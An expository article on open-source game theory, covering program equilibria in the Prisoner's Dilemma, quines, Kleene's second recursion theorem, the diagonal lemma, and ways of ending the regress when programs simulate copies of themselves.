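# Programs that simulate themselves: quines, self-reference and cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

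## Games in which programs read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games in which computer programs act for the players and can read each other's source code before choosing an action. Source code is the text a programmer writes, and it determines how the program will respond to any input. A program that can read its opponent's code therefore has, in principle, all the information it needs to work out what the opponent will do.

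The obvious way for a program to predict its opponent's action is to run the opponent's code with its own source as input. It can then choose the best reply. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered this design and saw that it fails when a program plays against a copy of itself. Each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither ever outputs an action. Researchers have since found several ways for such programs to reach an answer, and some of these lead both programs to cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts that neither will.

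### The Prisoner's Dilemma

That game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice first. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
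| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld explained the payoffs to Filan in episode 49 of the AXRP podcast. Each player either gives the other $3 or takes $1. Each gets $3 if both give and $1 if both take. If only one gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing.

Taking the dollar leaves a player 1 better off whatever the other player does, with 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. This means that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Howard adds that defection is the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may bring 0. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each.

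The dominance argument compares a player's two options while holding the other player's choice fixed. This is reasonable when two people choose in separate rooms, but not when the other player's choice can depend on how the first player decides.

### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses C or D for them. Each program runs with the other's source code as input, and its output becomes its player's action. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, the actions are *p*(*q*) and *q*(*p*), and player 1 receives *u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)), where *u*₁ gives player 1's payoff from the table. Neither program moves first, because each takes the other's source code as input, not its action.

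Formulations differ slightly in what else the programs receive as input and in what they output. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, give every program the source code of all the programs, including its own, while Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give it only the opponent's. Oesterheld notes that the choice does not affect his results, because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own source code (a quine). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets a program output a probability for each action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, instead use deterministic programs that receive random numbers as part of their input.

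The simplest programs ignore their input altogether:

```
def CooperateBot(opponent_source):
    return "C"

def DefectBot(opponent_source):
    return "D"
```

When CooperateBot plays DefectBot, CooperateBot's player gets 0 and DefectBot's player gets 4. DefectBot has exploited CooperateBot, meaning that it defected while CooperateBot cooperated. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call a program unexploitable if no opponent can do this to it. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates. A better program would be unexploitable and still cooperate with some opponents.

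Such a program has to use its input. Oesterheld gave Filan a deliberately silly example, a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a" and otherwise defects. There is no good reason to submit this program, but it is enough to refute the dominance argument. DefectBot as written above has a "D" in fifth place, so the program defects against it and DefectBot earns 1. A version of CooperateBot with an "a" in that position earns 3. A defecting program with the "a" earns 4, so the silly program is exploitable too. Defecting is still the better response to any fixed action, but DefectBot is not the best program to submit against every opponent.

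A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two DefectBots form one, since any replacement still faces defection and earns at most 1. The same reasoning works for other games. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if the players choose definite actions in an equilibrium of the original game, programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium. Two CooperateBots do not form an equilibrium, because either player can switch to DefectBot and raise their payoff from 3 to 4.

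Mutual cooperation is stable if the two programs cooperate with each other and neither can be exploited. A player who switches to another program could improve on the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 only by getting 4. That would require exploiting the other player's program, which is impossible by assumption. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, meets this condition when both players use it.

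The equilibrium is between the people who submit the programs. The programs don't compare payoffs, and DefectBot's code doesn't contain any. Critch and colleagues distinguish the game between the designers from the game between their programs, and they argue that the second should be studied in its own right. If designers can't foresee what their two programs will do when they meet, it makes little sense to model the designers as being in equilibrium.

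### Origins

Howard started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation will reason the same way and reach the same choice, so each should cooperate. The argument relies heavily on the word "rational", and Howard wanted a model that did without it. He replaced the players with programs and counted two programs as the same type if they had the same text. He credits the idea of recognising types to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, in this case a program. But according to Barasz and colleagues, Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, and they quote a passage in which he demands that rational players be able to exploit bad play.

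Howard's model led him to a program that recognises its own text and cooperates with copies of itself. Just before his article went to press, he discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Oesterheld also traces the program to a section of Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* and to Tennenholtz's 2004 article. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also proved folk theorems, which describe all the payoffs that equilibria of this kind can reach.

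Tennenholtz also coined the term "program equilibrium". He built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file that other programs can read and compare. He was motivated by software that acts for users on the Internet, such as bidding agents in online auctions. In his example of the dilemma, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Critch and colleagues extend the model to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system managing its donations.

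### Programs that never halt

The payoff table has an entry for every pair of actions, but none for a program that never outputs an action. Ordinary programming languages allow such programs, so every version of the program game needs a rule for them, and that rule affects which programs are worth submitting.

Tennenholtz bars programs that might never halt by using a programming language with no loops, in which every program must stop. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, explains that this restriction avoids the regress in which each player simulates the other. For richer languages, Tennenholtz would require each program to reach an action regardless of what the others submit. Duclaux and colleagues place the condition on the whole collection of admissible programs, which they call mutually halting if each program halts against every program in the collection,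 including itself. Either condition excludes the naive simulator, which simply runs its opponent, because it does not halt against its own copy, although it does halt against CooperateBot and DefectBot. Barring such programs prevents players from stalling, but anyone who wants to use simulation must first design a simulator that is sure to stop. Howard's tournament rules similarly require an answer within a fixed time or number of steps.

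Oesterheld mentions a gentler alternative to barring programs that might not halt, which is to count non-halting as a default action, such as defection. Two naive simulators then earn 1 each, as if both had defected. Stalling becomes equivalent to defecting, so a player gains nothing by making its opponent stall. In other games, the default action may be one that a player wants its opponent to take, and the player can then benefit from making the opponent stall.

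Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined when a program fails to halt. To decide whether a program is a best response, they compare it only with alternatives that halt with probability 1 against the given opponents, and they exclude all other deviations rather than counting them as bad. Without further restrictions, this would produce some odd equilibria. For example, suppose a program defects against CooperateBot and runs for ever against anything else. CooperateBot is then a best response because no other program makes its opponent halt. The pair counts as an equilibrium with payoffs of 0 and 4, although CooperateBot's player could use DefectBot to guarantee a payoff of 1 against any program that halts. Cooper and colleagues recognise this danger and restrict the more general programs they study to rule out strategic non-halting.

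Fortnow allows any program but reduces a player's payoff for running time. Each step of computation multiplies the payoff by a number slightly below 1. He suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a program that runs for a trillion steps keeps about 37 per cent of its payoff. A player whose program never halts gets zero. If the other program does halt, its player gets the highest payoff possible for its action, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, less the reduction for running time. Under this rule two naive simulators get 0 each, less than two defectors would, so nobody has a reason to stall. But players now have a good reason to make the opponent stall, because a defector who does so gets the 4 that normally requires the opponent to cooperate. A rule could remove both temptations by scoring the stalled player as if that player had cooperated, and the opponent as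 if the stalled player had defected.

### What "safely" can mean

Saying that a program can safely simulate its opponent can mean that the simulation halts, that its result matches what happens in the real game, or that the opponent can't exploit the program's use of simulation. A method can be safe in one of these senses but not in the others.

Whether a simulation halts depends on the pair of programs. For example, the naive simulator halts against DefectBot but not against itself. A simulation that halts may still give the wrong answer about the real game, for example because it accurately simulates the opponent playing against a different program. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when a simulation shows its opponent cooperating with CooperateBot. An opponent that cooperates only with CooperateBot will pass this check and then defect in the real game.

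A simulation can also mispredict an opponent that acts randomly. If the opponent decides by a fair coin toss and the simulator copies the move it observed, the toss in the simulation is independent of the toss in the real game, so in a quarter of games the simulator cooperates while the opponent defects. A third problem arises if the opponent can detect that it is being simulated, since it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated program receives nothing that would distinguish its run from the real one.

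The program can still go wrong in how it responds to the simulation's outcome, or to the lack of one. Howard describes a program that simulates its opponent for *N* steps, copies the opponent's action if one appears in that time, and otherwise defects. Suppose a programmer changes only the last instruction, so that the program cooperates when time runs out. The simulation still always halts, and any action it observes from a deterministic opponent is still the true one. But an opponent that idles for *N* steps and then defects now gets a payoff of 4 every time, whereas it would get 1 against Howard's version.

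## How a program gets hold of its own source code

A program that runs its opponent must supply its own source code as the input, and CliqueBot must compare its own source with its opponent's. But in many versions of the program game, a program receives only its opponent's source. Nakayama studies such a game in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* and points out that the existence of a program that recognises its own copy is then not trivial.

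A program can't contain its entire text as a quotation, because the text plus its quotation marks would be longer than the program itself. On an ordinary computer, the program could read its own file from the disk, but a program in a game may have no disk to read, and the standard mathematical models of computation don't include one.

### A quine in two lines

The solution is to quote everything except the quotation, and to have the program fill in the missing part when it runs. Here is a complete Python program that does this:

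```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole program. Written out with its line break, which Python abbreviates to `\n`, the template is:

```
t = %r
print(t %% t)
```

The template contains the whole program except for a quoted copy of the template itself, and `%r` marks where that copy belongs. The first line of the program stores the template as `t`. The second line computes `t % t`, which fills the gap in the template on the left with the value on the right, which is also the template. `%r` makes Python insert that value in quoted form, with quotation marks around it and the line break written as `\n`. Python also turns the doubled `%%` into a single `%`. The result is the program's two lines, character for character, and `print` outputs them.

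A program can produce its own source code from a shorter text that it contains and uses twice, once as a template and once as the text inserted into it. The program doesn't need to contain a quotation of its full text, which would be longer than the program itself. Douglas Hofstadter named such programs quines in 1979, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

Printing is only one thing to do with the completed text. The next program stores it under the name `me` and measures it:

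```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The program prints 67, the number of characters in its own source. To add another instruction, the programmer writes it once in the program and once in the template. If the last line instead compares `me` with the opponent's source and returns C or D, the program is CliqueBot.

### Kleene's second recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this method works for every computation. His proof relies on a simpler fact, the s-m-n theorem, which says that fixing one of a program's inputs is a mechanical operation on its text. Take a program *e* with two inputs, and a value *a* for the first of them. There is a computable function *S* that turns *e* and *a* into the text of a new program with one input, *S*(*e*, *a*), which behaves like *e* with *a* already filled in:

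*S*(*e*, *a*)(*x*) = *e*(*a*, *x*).

In Python, *S* could write a line that sets the first input to *a* and put the text of *e* below it. *S* never has to run *e*. The equals sign means that both sides give the same output or both run forever.

The second recursion theorem concerns any computation *f*(*s*, *x*) that takes a source code *s* and a further input *x*. It says that there is a program *z* such that, for every *x*,

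*z*(*x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

So *z* receives only *x*, yet it outputs what *f* would output if someone had also supplied the source code of *z*. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives the proof in essentially one line. Let *e* be a program that computes *f*(*S*(*t*, *t*), *x*) from two inputs *t* and *x*. Such a program exists because both *f* and *S* are computable. Now let *z* be *S*(*e*, *e*), the program *e* with its own text filled in as its first input. Then

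*z*(*x*) = *S*(*e*, *e*)(*x*) = *e*(*e*, *x*) = *f*(*S*(*e*, *e*), *x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

The second equality follows from the s-m-n theorem, the third from the definition of *e*, and the last from the definition of *z*. The program *e* corresponds to the template in the Python quine, and *S*(*e*, *e*) corresponds to `t % t`.

Kleene's own proof takes up the last two lines of a section in a short note. According to Moschovakis, when some of Kleene's students asked him how he had found it, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property.

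A quine is the special case in which *f* ignores *x* and returns *s*. Other choices of *f* give programs for the game. If *f* returns C when *x* equals *s* and D otherwise, *z* is CliqueBot, and Nakayama uses the theorem to prove that such a program exists. If *f* runs *x* with *s* as its input and returns the result, *z* is the naive simulator. *f* can also edit *s* before using it. For example, it could run the opponent against a version of *z* that always defects, to check whether the opponent would respond differently.

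None of this depends on Python's formatting codes. Moschovakis uses the theorem to construct, for any alphabet of at least three symbols, a self-reproducing Turing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and this one starts with a blank tape and ends with its own description on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* notes that the theorem's proof needs only a numbering of programs for which the s-m-n theorem holds.

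The theorem guarantees that *z* exists, but not that it halts. Suppose *f*(*s*, *x*) runs the program *s* on *x* and returns the opposite action. The theorem then gives a program *z* whose output, if it had one, would be the opposite of itself. There is no contradiction, because *z* never outputs anything, like the naive simulator against its own copy.

### The same construction for logical formulas

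Some of the programs in later sections search for proofs about their opponents, and logicians study these programs as formulas. A formula that refers to itself raises the same difficulty as a program that contains its own text. The lecture notes *Self-reference Theorem* start with an English sentence by Quine that avoids this difficulty. It is the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation", written first in quotation marks and then without them. It describes how to construct a sentence, and following the description produces Quine's sentence itself.

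The diagonal lemma does this in arithmetic. Every formula has a Gödel number, so a formula about numbers can also be about formulas. Write ⌜*A*⌝ for the Gödel number of *A*. The lemma says that for any formula *A*(*x*) with one free variable, there is a sentence *D* for which a formal system with enough arithmetic proves

*D* ↔ *A*(⌜*D*⌝).

*D* is true exactly when its own Gödel number has the property *A*. If *A* is "no proof of the formula with this number exists", then *D* is the sentence Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorem.

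The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses substitution. Let sub(*n*, *m*) be the Gödel number of the formula you get by putting the number *m* in place of the variable in formula number *n*. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can describe it. Let *B*(*x*) be the formula *A*(sub(*x*, *x*)), let *k* be its Gödel number, and let *D* be *B*(*k*). By the definition of *B*, the sentence *D* amounts to *A*(sub(*k*, *k*)). Formula number *k* is *B*(*x*), and putting *k* in place of *x* gives *B*(*k*), which is *D*. So sub(*k*, *k*) is the Gödel number of *D*, and *D* is equivalent to *A*(⌜*D*⌝).

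The steps match those of the quine and the recursion theorem:

| | Python quine | Recursion theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | `t` | *e* | *B*(*x*), with number *k* |
| Template filled with itself | `t % t` | *S*(*e*, *e*) | sub(*k*, *k*) |
| Result | the program's source | the program *z* | the number of the sentence *D* |

Barasz and colleagues introduce their players as programs but prove their theorems about formulas of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, because proofs about programs that call each other need awkward bounds on proof length. A player is then a formula *X* with one free variable. It cooperates with *Y* if the formula is true when the Gödel number of *Y* replaces the variable, and it defects if the formula is false. FairBot's definition refers to FairBot, so it needs the recursion theorem as a program and the diagonal lemma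 as a formula. Barasz and colleagues call both techniques "quining", since either one lets an author write "this program" in a definition and know that some program or formula satisfies it.

### Passing the source as an input

More simply, whoever runs the game can give each program its own source code along with the opponent's. Oesterheld generally assumes this, and his pseudocode lists "this program" among the inputs, although his results don't depend on the assumption.

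By the recursion theorem, a program that must be given its own source can be converted into one that needs no such input. Suppose a designer has written a program *P*(*s*, *x*) that expects its own source as *s* and the opponent's as *x*. Applying the theorem to *P* gives a program *z* with *z*(*x*) = *P*(*z*, *x*), which needs only the opponent's source and acts as *P* would with the source of *z* as its first input. Conversely, a quining program can run where programs are given their own source, because it can ignore that input. The text of *z* differs from that of *P*, so a program that compares texts will treat them as different opponents. But the arguments for cooperation require only that a program has its own correct source, wherever it came from. Oesterheld has written a quining version of εGroundedFairBot in a dialect of Lisp, and he notes that McAfee and Rubinstein had already discussed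 quines in program games.

An editing mistake can break a quining program in a way that it can't break a program that receives its source as an input. A quine's stored text is correct only if its programmer keeps the program and the template in step. Suppose someone adds a comment to the end of a quining CliqueBot and forgets to add it to the template. The edited program still computes the old text as its own, so it cooperates with the original CliqueBot and defects against exact copies of itself. The original defects against the edited program because the edited text doesn't match its own, so the comment has made a previously unexploitable program exploitable. If the program received its source as an input, two edited copies would still cooperate.

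Nakayama calls a program self-sacrificing if it defects against itself and cooperates with some other program, and proves that whenever a self-recognising program exists, so does a self-sacrificing one. The edited CliqueBot is an example.

### Having the code without knowing the behaviour

With quining, a program can have the complete source of both players. If both are deterministic, their code determines what they will do, but working that out can be hard. For example, an opponent could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and cooperate as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Its code takes only a few lines, but predicting whether it ever cooperates means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which says that there is no such number.

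One might still hope for a general method that handles every opponent, however long it takes. Quining itself rules this out. Suppose somebody has written a program `Predict` that always halts, and that correctly returns the action of any program *p* against any program *q* whenever *p* outputs one. Then a programmer could write the following, where the first line stands for the quining steps:

```
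def Contrary(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if Predict(me, opponent_source) == "C":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

`Contrary` always halts, because `Predict` does. It defects if `Predict` returns C for it and cooperates otherwise. The prediction is wrong either way, so `Predict` cannot exist.

The argument doesn't rule out a method that is always right when it answers but sometimes gives no answer. Simulating a deterministic opponent is one such method. If `Contrary` simulated itself instead of calling `Predict`, the simulation would never finish, so it would never return a wrong prediction.

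The best-known result of this type is that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2005) proves this with a machine that applies the supposed test to its own description, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will halt and halts if the test predicts that it won't.

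The only difficulty is showing that a program never halts. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no amount of waiting will show that it runs forever, since it might always halt at the next step. Whether a program halts within a million steps is easy to check by running it for that many steps.

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case which ones do. The recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose `Test` decides the property, program `A` has it, and program `B` lacks it. A third program can apply `Test` to its own source, then act like `B` if `Test` returns yes and like `A` if it returns no. `Test` is therefore wrong about the third program.

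No algorithm can determine for every program whether it cooperates with CooperateBot, or whether it halts against every opponent. A tournament organiser therefore has no general test for picking out the submissions that always halt.

The theorem also covers the property "always acts exactly like DefectBot". No program can therefore decide whether two given programs always act alike, because it could then decide this property by comparing any submission with DefectBot. CliqueBot rejects a copy of itself with one extra space. The natural improvement would be to cooperate with every program that behaves the same way, whatever its text, but no program can check this in general. Nakayama's extension of CliqueBot instead recognises related programs by a relation that a program can decide.

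Rice's theorem does not cover some of the properties that matter most in the game, because they depend on a program's text as well as its outputs. CliqueBot and the version with the stray comment both cooperate with the original CliqueBot's text and defect against everything else, so their outputs always match. But only the original cooperates with its own copy, and only the original is unexploitable. The method of proof still works for these properties. If `Test` decided whether a program is unexploitable, a program could run `Test` on its own source and make the answer wrong, by always cooperating if the answer was yes and always defecting if it was no.

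A language in which every program halts, like the one Tennenholtz uses, removes the halting problem but restricts simulation. If one program could run every other program in the language, it would be a working `Predict`, and a programmer could use it to write `Contrary`. So if the language allows quining and a choice between two actions, it cannot contain a general simulator for its own programs, although they can still read and compare each other's code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar argument for the primitive recursive functions, a large class of functions whose computations always halt.

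These theorems apply to tests that must give a correct verdict on every program. A program can instead use a test that recognises easy cases, such as DefectBot, whose behaviour is obvious from its one line of code, and returns no verdict on the rest. If the program cooperates only when the test shows that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects, it will miss some chances to cooperate but will never be exploited.

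## What happens when a program runs a copy of itself

The naive simulator runs its opponent and copies the action it observes:

```
def NaiveSimulator(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    return run(opponent_source, me)
```

Here `run(p, q)` runs the program `p` on input `q` and returns its output. The naive simulator works if the players submit their programs one after the other. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, a player who submits it first gives the second player a reason to cooperate. The second player then earns 3 by submitting CooperateBot and only 1 by submitting DefectBot. The design fails if both players submit the naive simulator.

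### The regress, call by call

Each program now receives a source code that is identical to its own. Player 1's program proceeds as follows:

1. NaiveSimulator starts, with NaiveSimulator's source as input. It obtains its own source and reaches the last line, which runs the opponent.
2. The opponent is NaiveSimulator, and its input is NaiveSimulator's source. It obtains its own source and reaches the last line, which runs its opponent.
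3. That opponent is again NaiveSimulator with NaiveSimulator's source as input, and so on.

Each call waits for the next one to return, and there is no last call. Player 2's program gets stuck the same way, so neither player gets an action. On a real computer, the unfinished calls pile up until the memory is full. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* describes the same cascade in a Turing machine that receives its own description. Information about the machine replicates along the tape, and each deeper level represents it more indirectly.

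The same regress arises outside games. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes a version that Karl Popper called the "paradox of Tristram Shandy", after the fictional narrator who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it. To predict yourself completely, you have to predict yourself making that prediction, then predict yourself predicting that, and so on without end.

### Why a run cannot contain itself

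Suppose the naive simulator did halt against its own copy, after *T* steps. Its run would contain a complete run of the same program on the same input, which also takes *T* steps. It would then need at least one more step to return the result, so *T* would have to be at least *T* + 1, which is impossible. A program that begins by simulating itself on its own input, step by step and to the end, therefore never finishes the simulation, however fast the computer is and whatever the program would do with the result.

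*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) applies the same reasoning to programs with a time limit. A program that simulates another to find out whether it halts within *T* steps may have to follow all *T* steps, and then needs one more to output the answer. A program limited to *T* steps can therefore determine its own behaviour only up to step *T* − 1. A program with a much higher limit does not have this problem. Sung's proof assumes that the structure of the simulated program offers no shortcut, but some programs do offer one. For example, if a version of DefectBot counts to a billion before it defects, anyone reading the code can see that it will defect long before it finishes counting.

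But no shortcut works for every program. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) considers decision makers that have *T* steps to answer yes or no, with silence counting as no. Running one for *T* steps always reveals its answer, but Lloyd proves that no general method can always predict the answer within *T* steps. The proof adds a time limit to the argument against `Predict`, so that the contrary program must also answer within *T* steps. Lloyd cites a result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that time proportional to *T*² is enough to work out the contrary program's answers. A program can therefore predict opponents whose time limits are much lower than its own, but a copy of itself has the same limit.

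### Copying a copy and opposing a copy

A cleverer version of `run` could detect a request for a result it is already computing. It could then stop the regress, but it would still have to return an action, and it's not clear which one.

Suppose that a device could instantly and correctly report what any program will do. The naive simulator could then use the device to look up its copy's action and take the same action. If the device reports C, both programs cooperate, and if it reports D, both defect, so either report would be correct. If *x* is the action that the two copies share, the code's only condition is *x* = *x*, which both C and D satisfy, so the code does not determine which action they take.

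If the program instead does the opposite of what its copy does, the requirement becomes *x* = not *x*. Neither action satisfies this, so the device would be wrong whatever it reported.

Both programs simulate themselves forever when they run. The copying program has two consistent answers and needs a way to select one. The contrary program needs a different fix, because it has no consistent answer to select.

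If programs can act randomly, the contrary program has a consistent answer. Its probability of cooperating, *p*, must equal 1 − *p*, so *p* is ½. The copying program requires only that *p* = *p*, which is true of every probability. Filan said that the naive simulator could work with a reflective oracle, depending on which oracle it was. Reflective oracles are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, and that randomise where no definite answer would be consistent. One would expect the result to depend on the oracle, because both C and D are consistent for the naive simulator.

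### Outcomes defined by consistency

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge define the result of a game by consistency, without simulation. In their model, a player's strategy is a decision tree in which each branch has a condition about past, present or future actions, including the player's own. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has one condition, and cooperates if it is true and defects if it is false. An outcome is coherent if every player's action agrees with that player's condition, regardless of the payoffs.

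They show by example that a pair of strategies can have any number of coherent outcomes from none to four:

| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| player 1 defects | any condition | none |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | (C, C), (D, C) and (D, D) |
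| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

The top row describes two naive simulators. Mutual cooperation is one of their coherent outcomes. Rewording either condition without changing its meaning doesn't affect this, whereas CliqueBot would reject the reworded version. In a coherent outcome, a player who cooperates exactly when the other does is also never the only one to cooperate.

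The definition identifies the coherent outcomes, but a program has to output one action. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the approach is not an algorithm. Suppose two copying programs each worked out the coherent outcomes and independently picked one. If one picked (C, C) and the other picked (D, D), the first would cooperate and the second would defect, which is not a coherent outcome, and the cooperator would get 0. To avoid this, the programs would need to share a rule for selecting an outcome. A rule such as "choose (C, C) whenever it is coherent" would work for two copying programs, but it would give no action in the rows with no coherent outcome.

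Finding a coherent outcome can also be hard. Checking a proposed outcome is quick, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof uses both of the defects above to turn a logical formula into a game that has a coherent outcome exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Each variable becomes a player for whom either action is coherent, and one further player has a condition that contradicts itself unless those players' actions make the formula true.

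They also translate their strategies into logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules. Under the standard interpretation, a conclusion holds only if the rules force it. If two players each cooperate when the other does, both actions are left undefined, much as the naive simulators never output an action. To recover (C, C) and (D, D), van der Hoek and colleagues have to add a rule that each player takes exactly one action.

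### Timeouts

The simplest way to end the regress is to limit the simulation to *b* steps and take a default action if it has not finished by then. When two copies of such a program play each other, both always time out. The outer copy runs the inner one for *b* steps, but the inner copy has to run its own *b*-step simulation and then take at least one more step to output its default, so it is still running when the outer copy reaches its limit. Raising *b* only makes both copies run longer before they time out.

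The default therefore determines the outcome. With D as the default, as in Howard's program, two copies defect and get 1 each. A 2026 forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, uses the name BudgetBot for a version that waits one second and then defects.

If the default is C, two copies cooperate. The online notes *prisoners dilemma* propose this default for a program called SmartBot, which cooperates if it has reached no conclusion within, say, an hour. Two SmartBots get 3 each, but by then neither has determined anything about the other. An opponent can therefore exploit SmartBot as it can the altered version of Howard's program, by idling past the limit and then defecting.

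Giving the two programs different budgets produces an answer, but not a useful one. Suppose the larger budget is enough to simulate the other program's whole run. The program with the smaller budget times out and plays its default. The other program simulates this and copies the result, so both play the smaller-budget program's default. Among programs of this kind, one that defaults to D cooperates only with a smaller-budget program that defaults to C, and any opponent can exploit that smaller-budget program by idling until it times out and then playing D.

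### Depth counters

Instead of limiting time, one can limit how deeply the simulations are nested. Suppose every program receives a number along with its opponent's source, and passes on a smaller number whenever it runs another program. In the real game, the number is 2:

```
def DepthBot(opponent_source, depth):
    me = own_source()
    if depth == 0:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent_source, me, depth - 1)
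```

When DepthBot plays its copy, player 1's program at depth 2 runs player 2's program at depth 1, which runs player 1's program at depth 0. The depth-0 call returns C without running anything. The other two calls return the same action, so player 1's program cooperates. Player 2's program does the same, and both players get 3.

Unfortunately, the number also shows every program whether it is in a simulation. An opponent can cooperate at depths 0 and 1 and defect at depth 2:

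| Depth | DepthBot | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | copies the opponent at depth 0: C | C |
| 2 (the real game) | copies the opponent at depth 1: C | D |

DepthBot correctly simulates its opponent at depth 1, but the opponent acts differently in the real game, so the opponent gets 4 and DepthBot's player gets 0. Changing DepthBot's action at depth 0 to D doesn't help, because DepthBot never reaches depth 0 against this opponent. The change would only make two copies of DepthBot defect against each other. DepthBot also can't run its opponent at depth 2, because two copies doing this would bring back the regress. Starting from depth 100 has the same problem, because the opponent can defect at depth 100 and cooperate at every lower depth.

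A program can also contain the counter in its source. DepthBot₀ is CooperateBot, DepthBot₁ runs its opponent against DepthBot₀, and DepthBot₂ runs its opponent against DepthBot₁. Two copies of DepthBot₂ halt and cooperate after a few nested runs. But an opponent that reads the source can cooperate with DepthBot₁ and defect against DepthBot₂.

If the programs maintain the depth counter themselves, they may never halt. Suppose an opponent always runs DepthBot at depth 2, whatever number it received. DepthBot then runs the opponent at depth 1, the opponent runs DepthBot at depth 2 again, and so on forever. Whoever runs the game has to enforce the decrease in depth. A commenter on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests doing this with "gas", a total allowance of computation steps. When one program runs another, the steps count against the first program's allowance, so every chain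 of simulations ends.

Shared gas also avoids the timeout problem, because the inner program has a smaller allowance than the outer one and can finish first. A program could cooperate if it has too little gas left to run anything, and defect if its opponent uses up the gas it was given. Two copies would then cooperate, and an idling opponent would gain nothing. But if a program can see how much gas it has, it can recognize the real game by its full allowance and defect there, as DepthBot's opponent does.

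The same difficulty arises in repeated games when the players know which round is last. Cooper and colleagues compare their simulated programs, which can't tell that they are simulated, to players in a repeated game that may end after any round. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) similarly give each nested simulation a small chance of failure, so an agent can't be sure which level it is on.

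### Intercepting the inner call

Programmers discussing such tournaments on online forums proposed stopping the regress after one level. The program runs its opponent, but if the opponent tries to run the program, the program intercepts that call and supplies an assumed answer, such as C. It then copies whatever the opponent does.

When two copies of this program meet, the outer copy starts the inner one, intercepts the inner copy's call and answers C. The inner copy returns C, so the outer copy cooperates. In van der Hoek and colleagues' terms, the program checks whether (C, C) is coherent and chooses it if it is, so the assumption that the program cooperates turns out to be true. If the opponent defects in the simulation, the program defects too, which makes that assumption false. The simulation then shows how the opponent treats a cooperator, which may differ from what it does in the real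 game.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* examines how opponents could exploit such tests. The goal is to cooperate with "nice" programs, meaning those that won't exploit an opponent they believe will cooperate. The first attempt is the familiar test of running the opponent against CooperateBot. In the post's example, an exploiter beats this test by calling its own opponent with no source code as input. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the exploiter cooperates with it. The testing program crashes when it tries to run the missing source, and the exploiter then defects.

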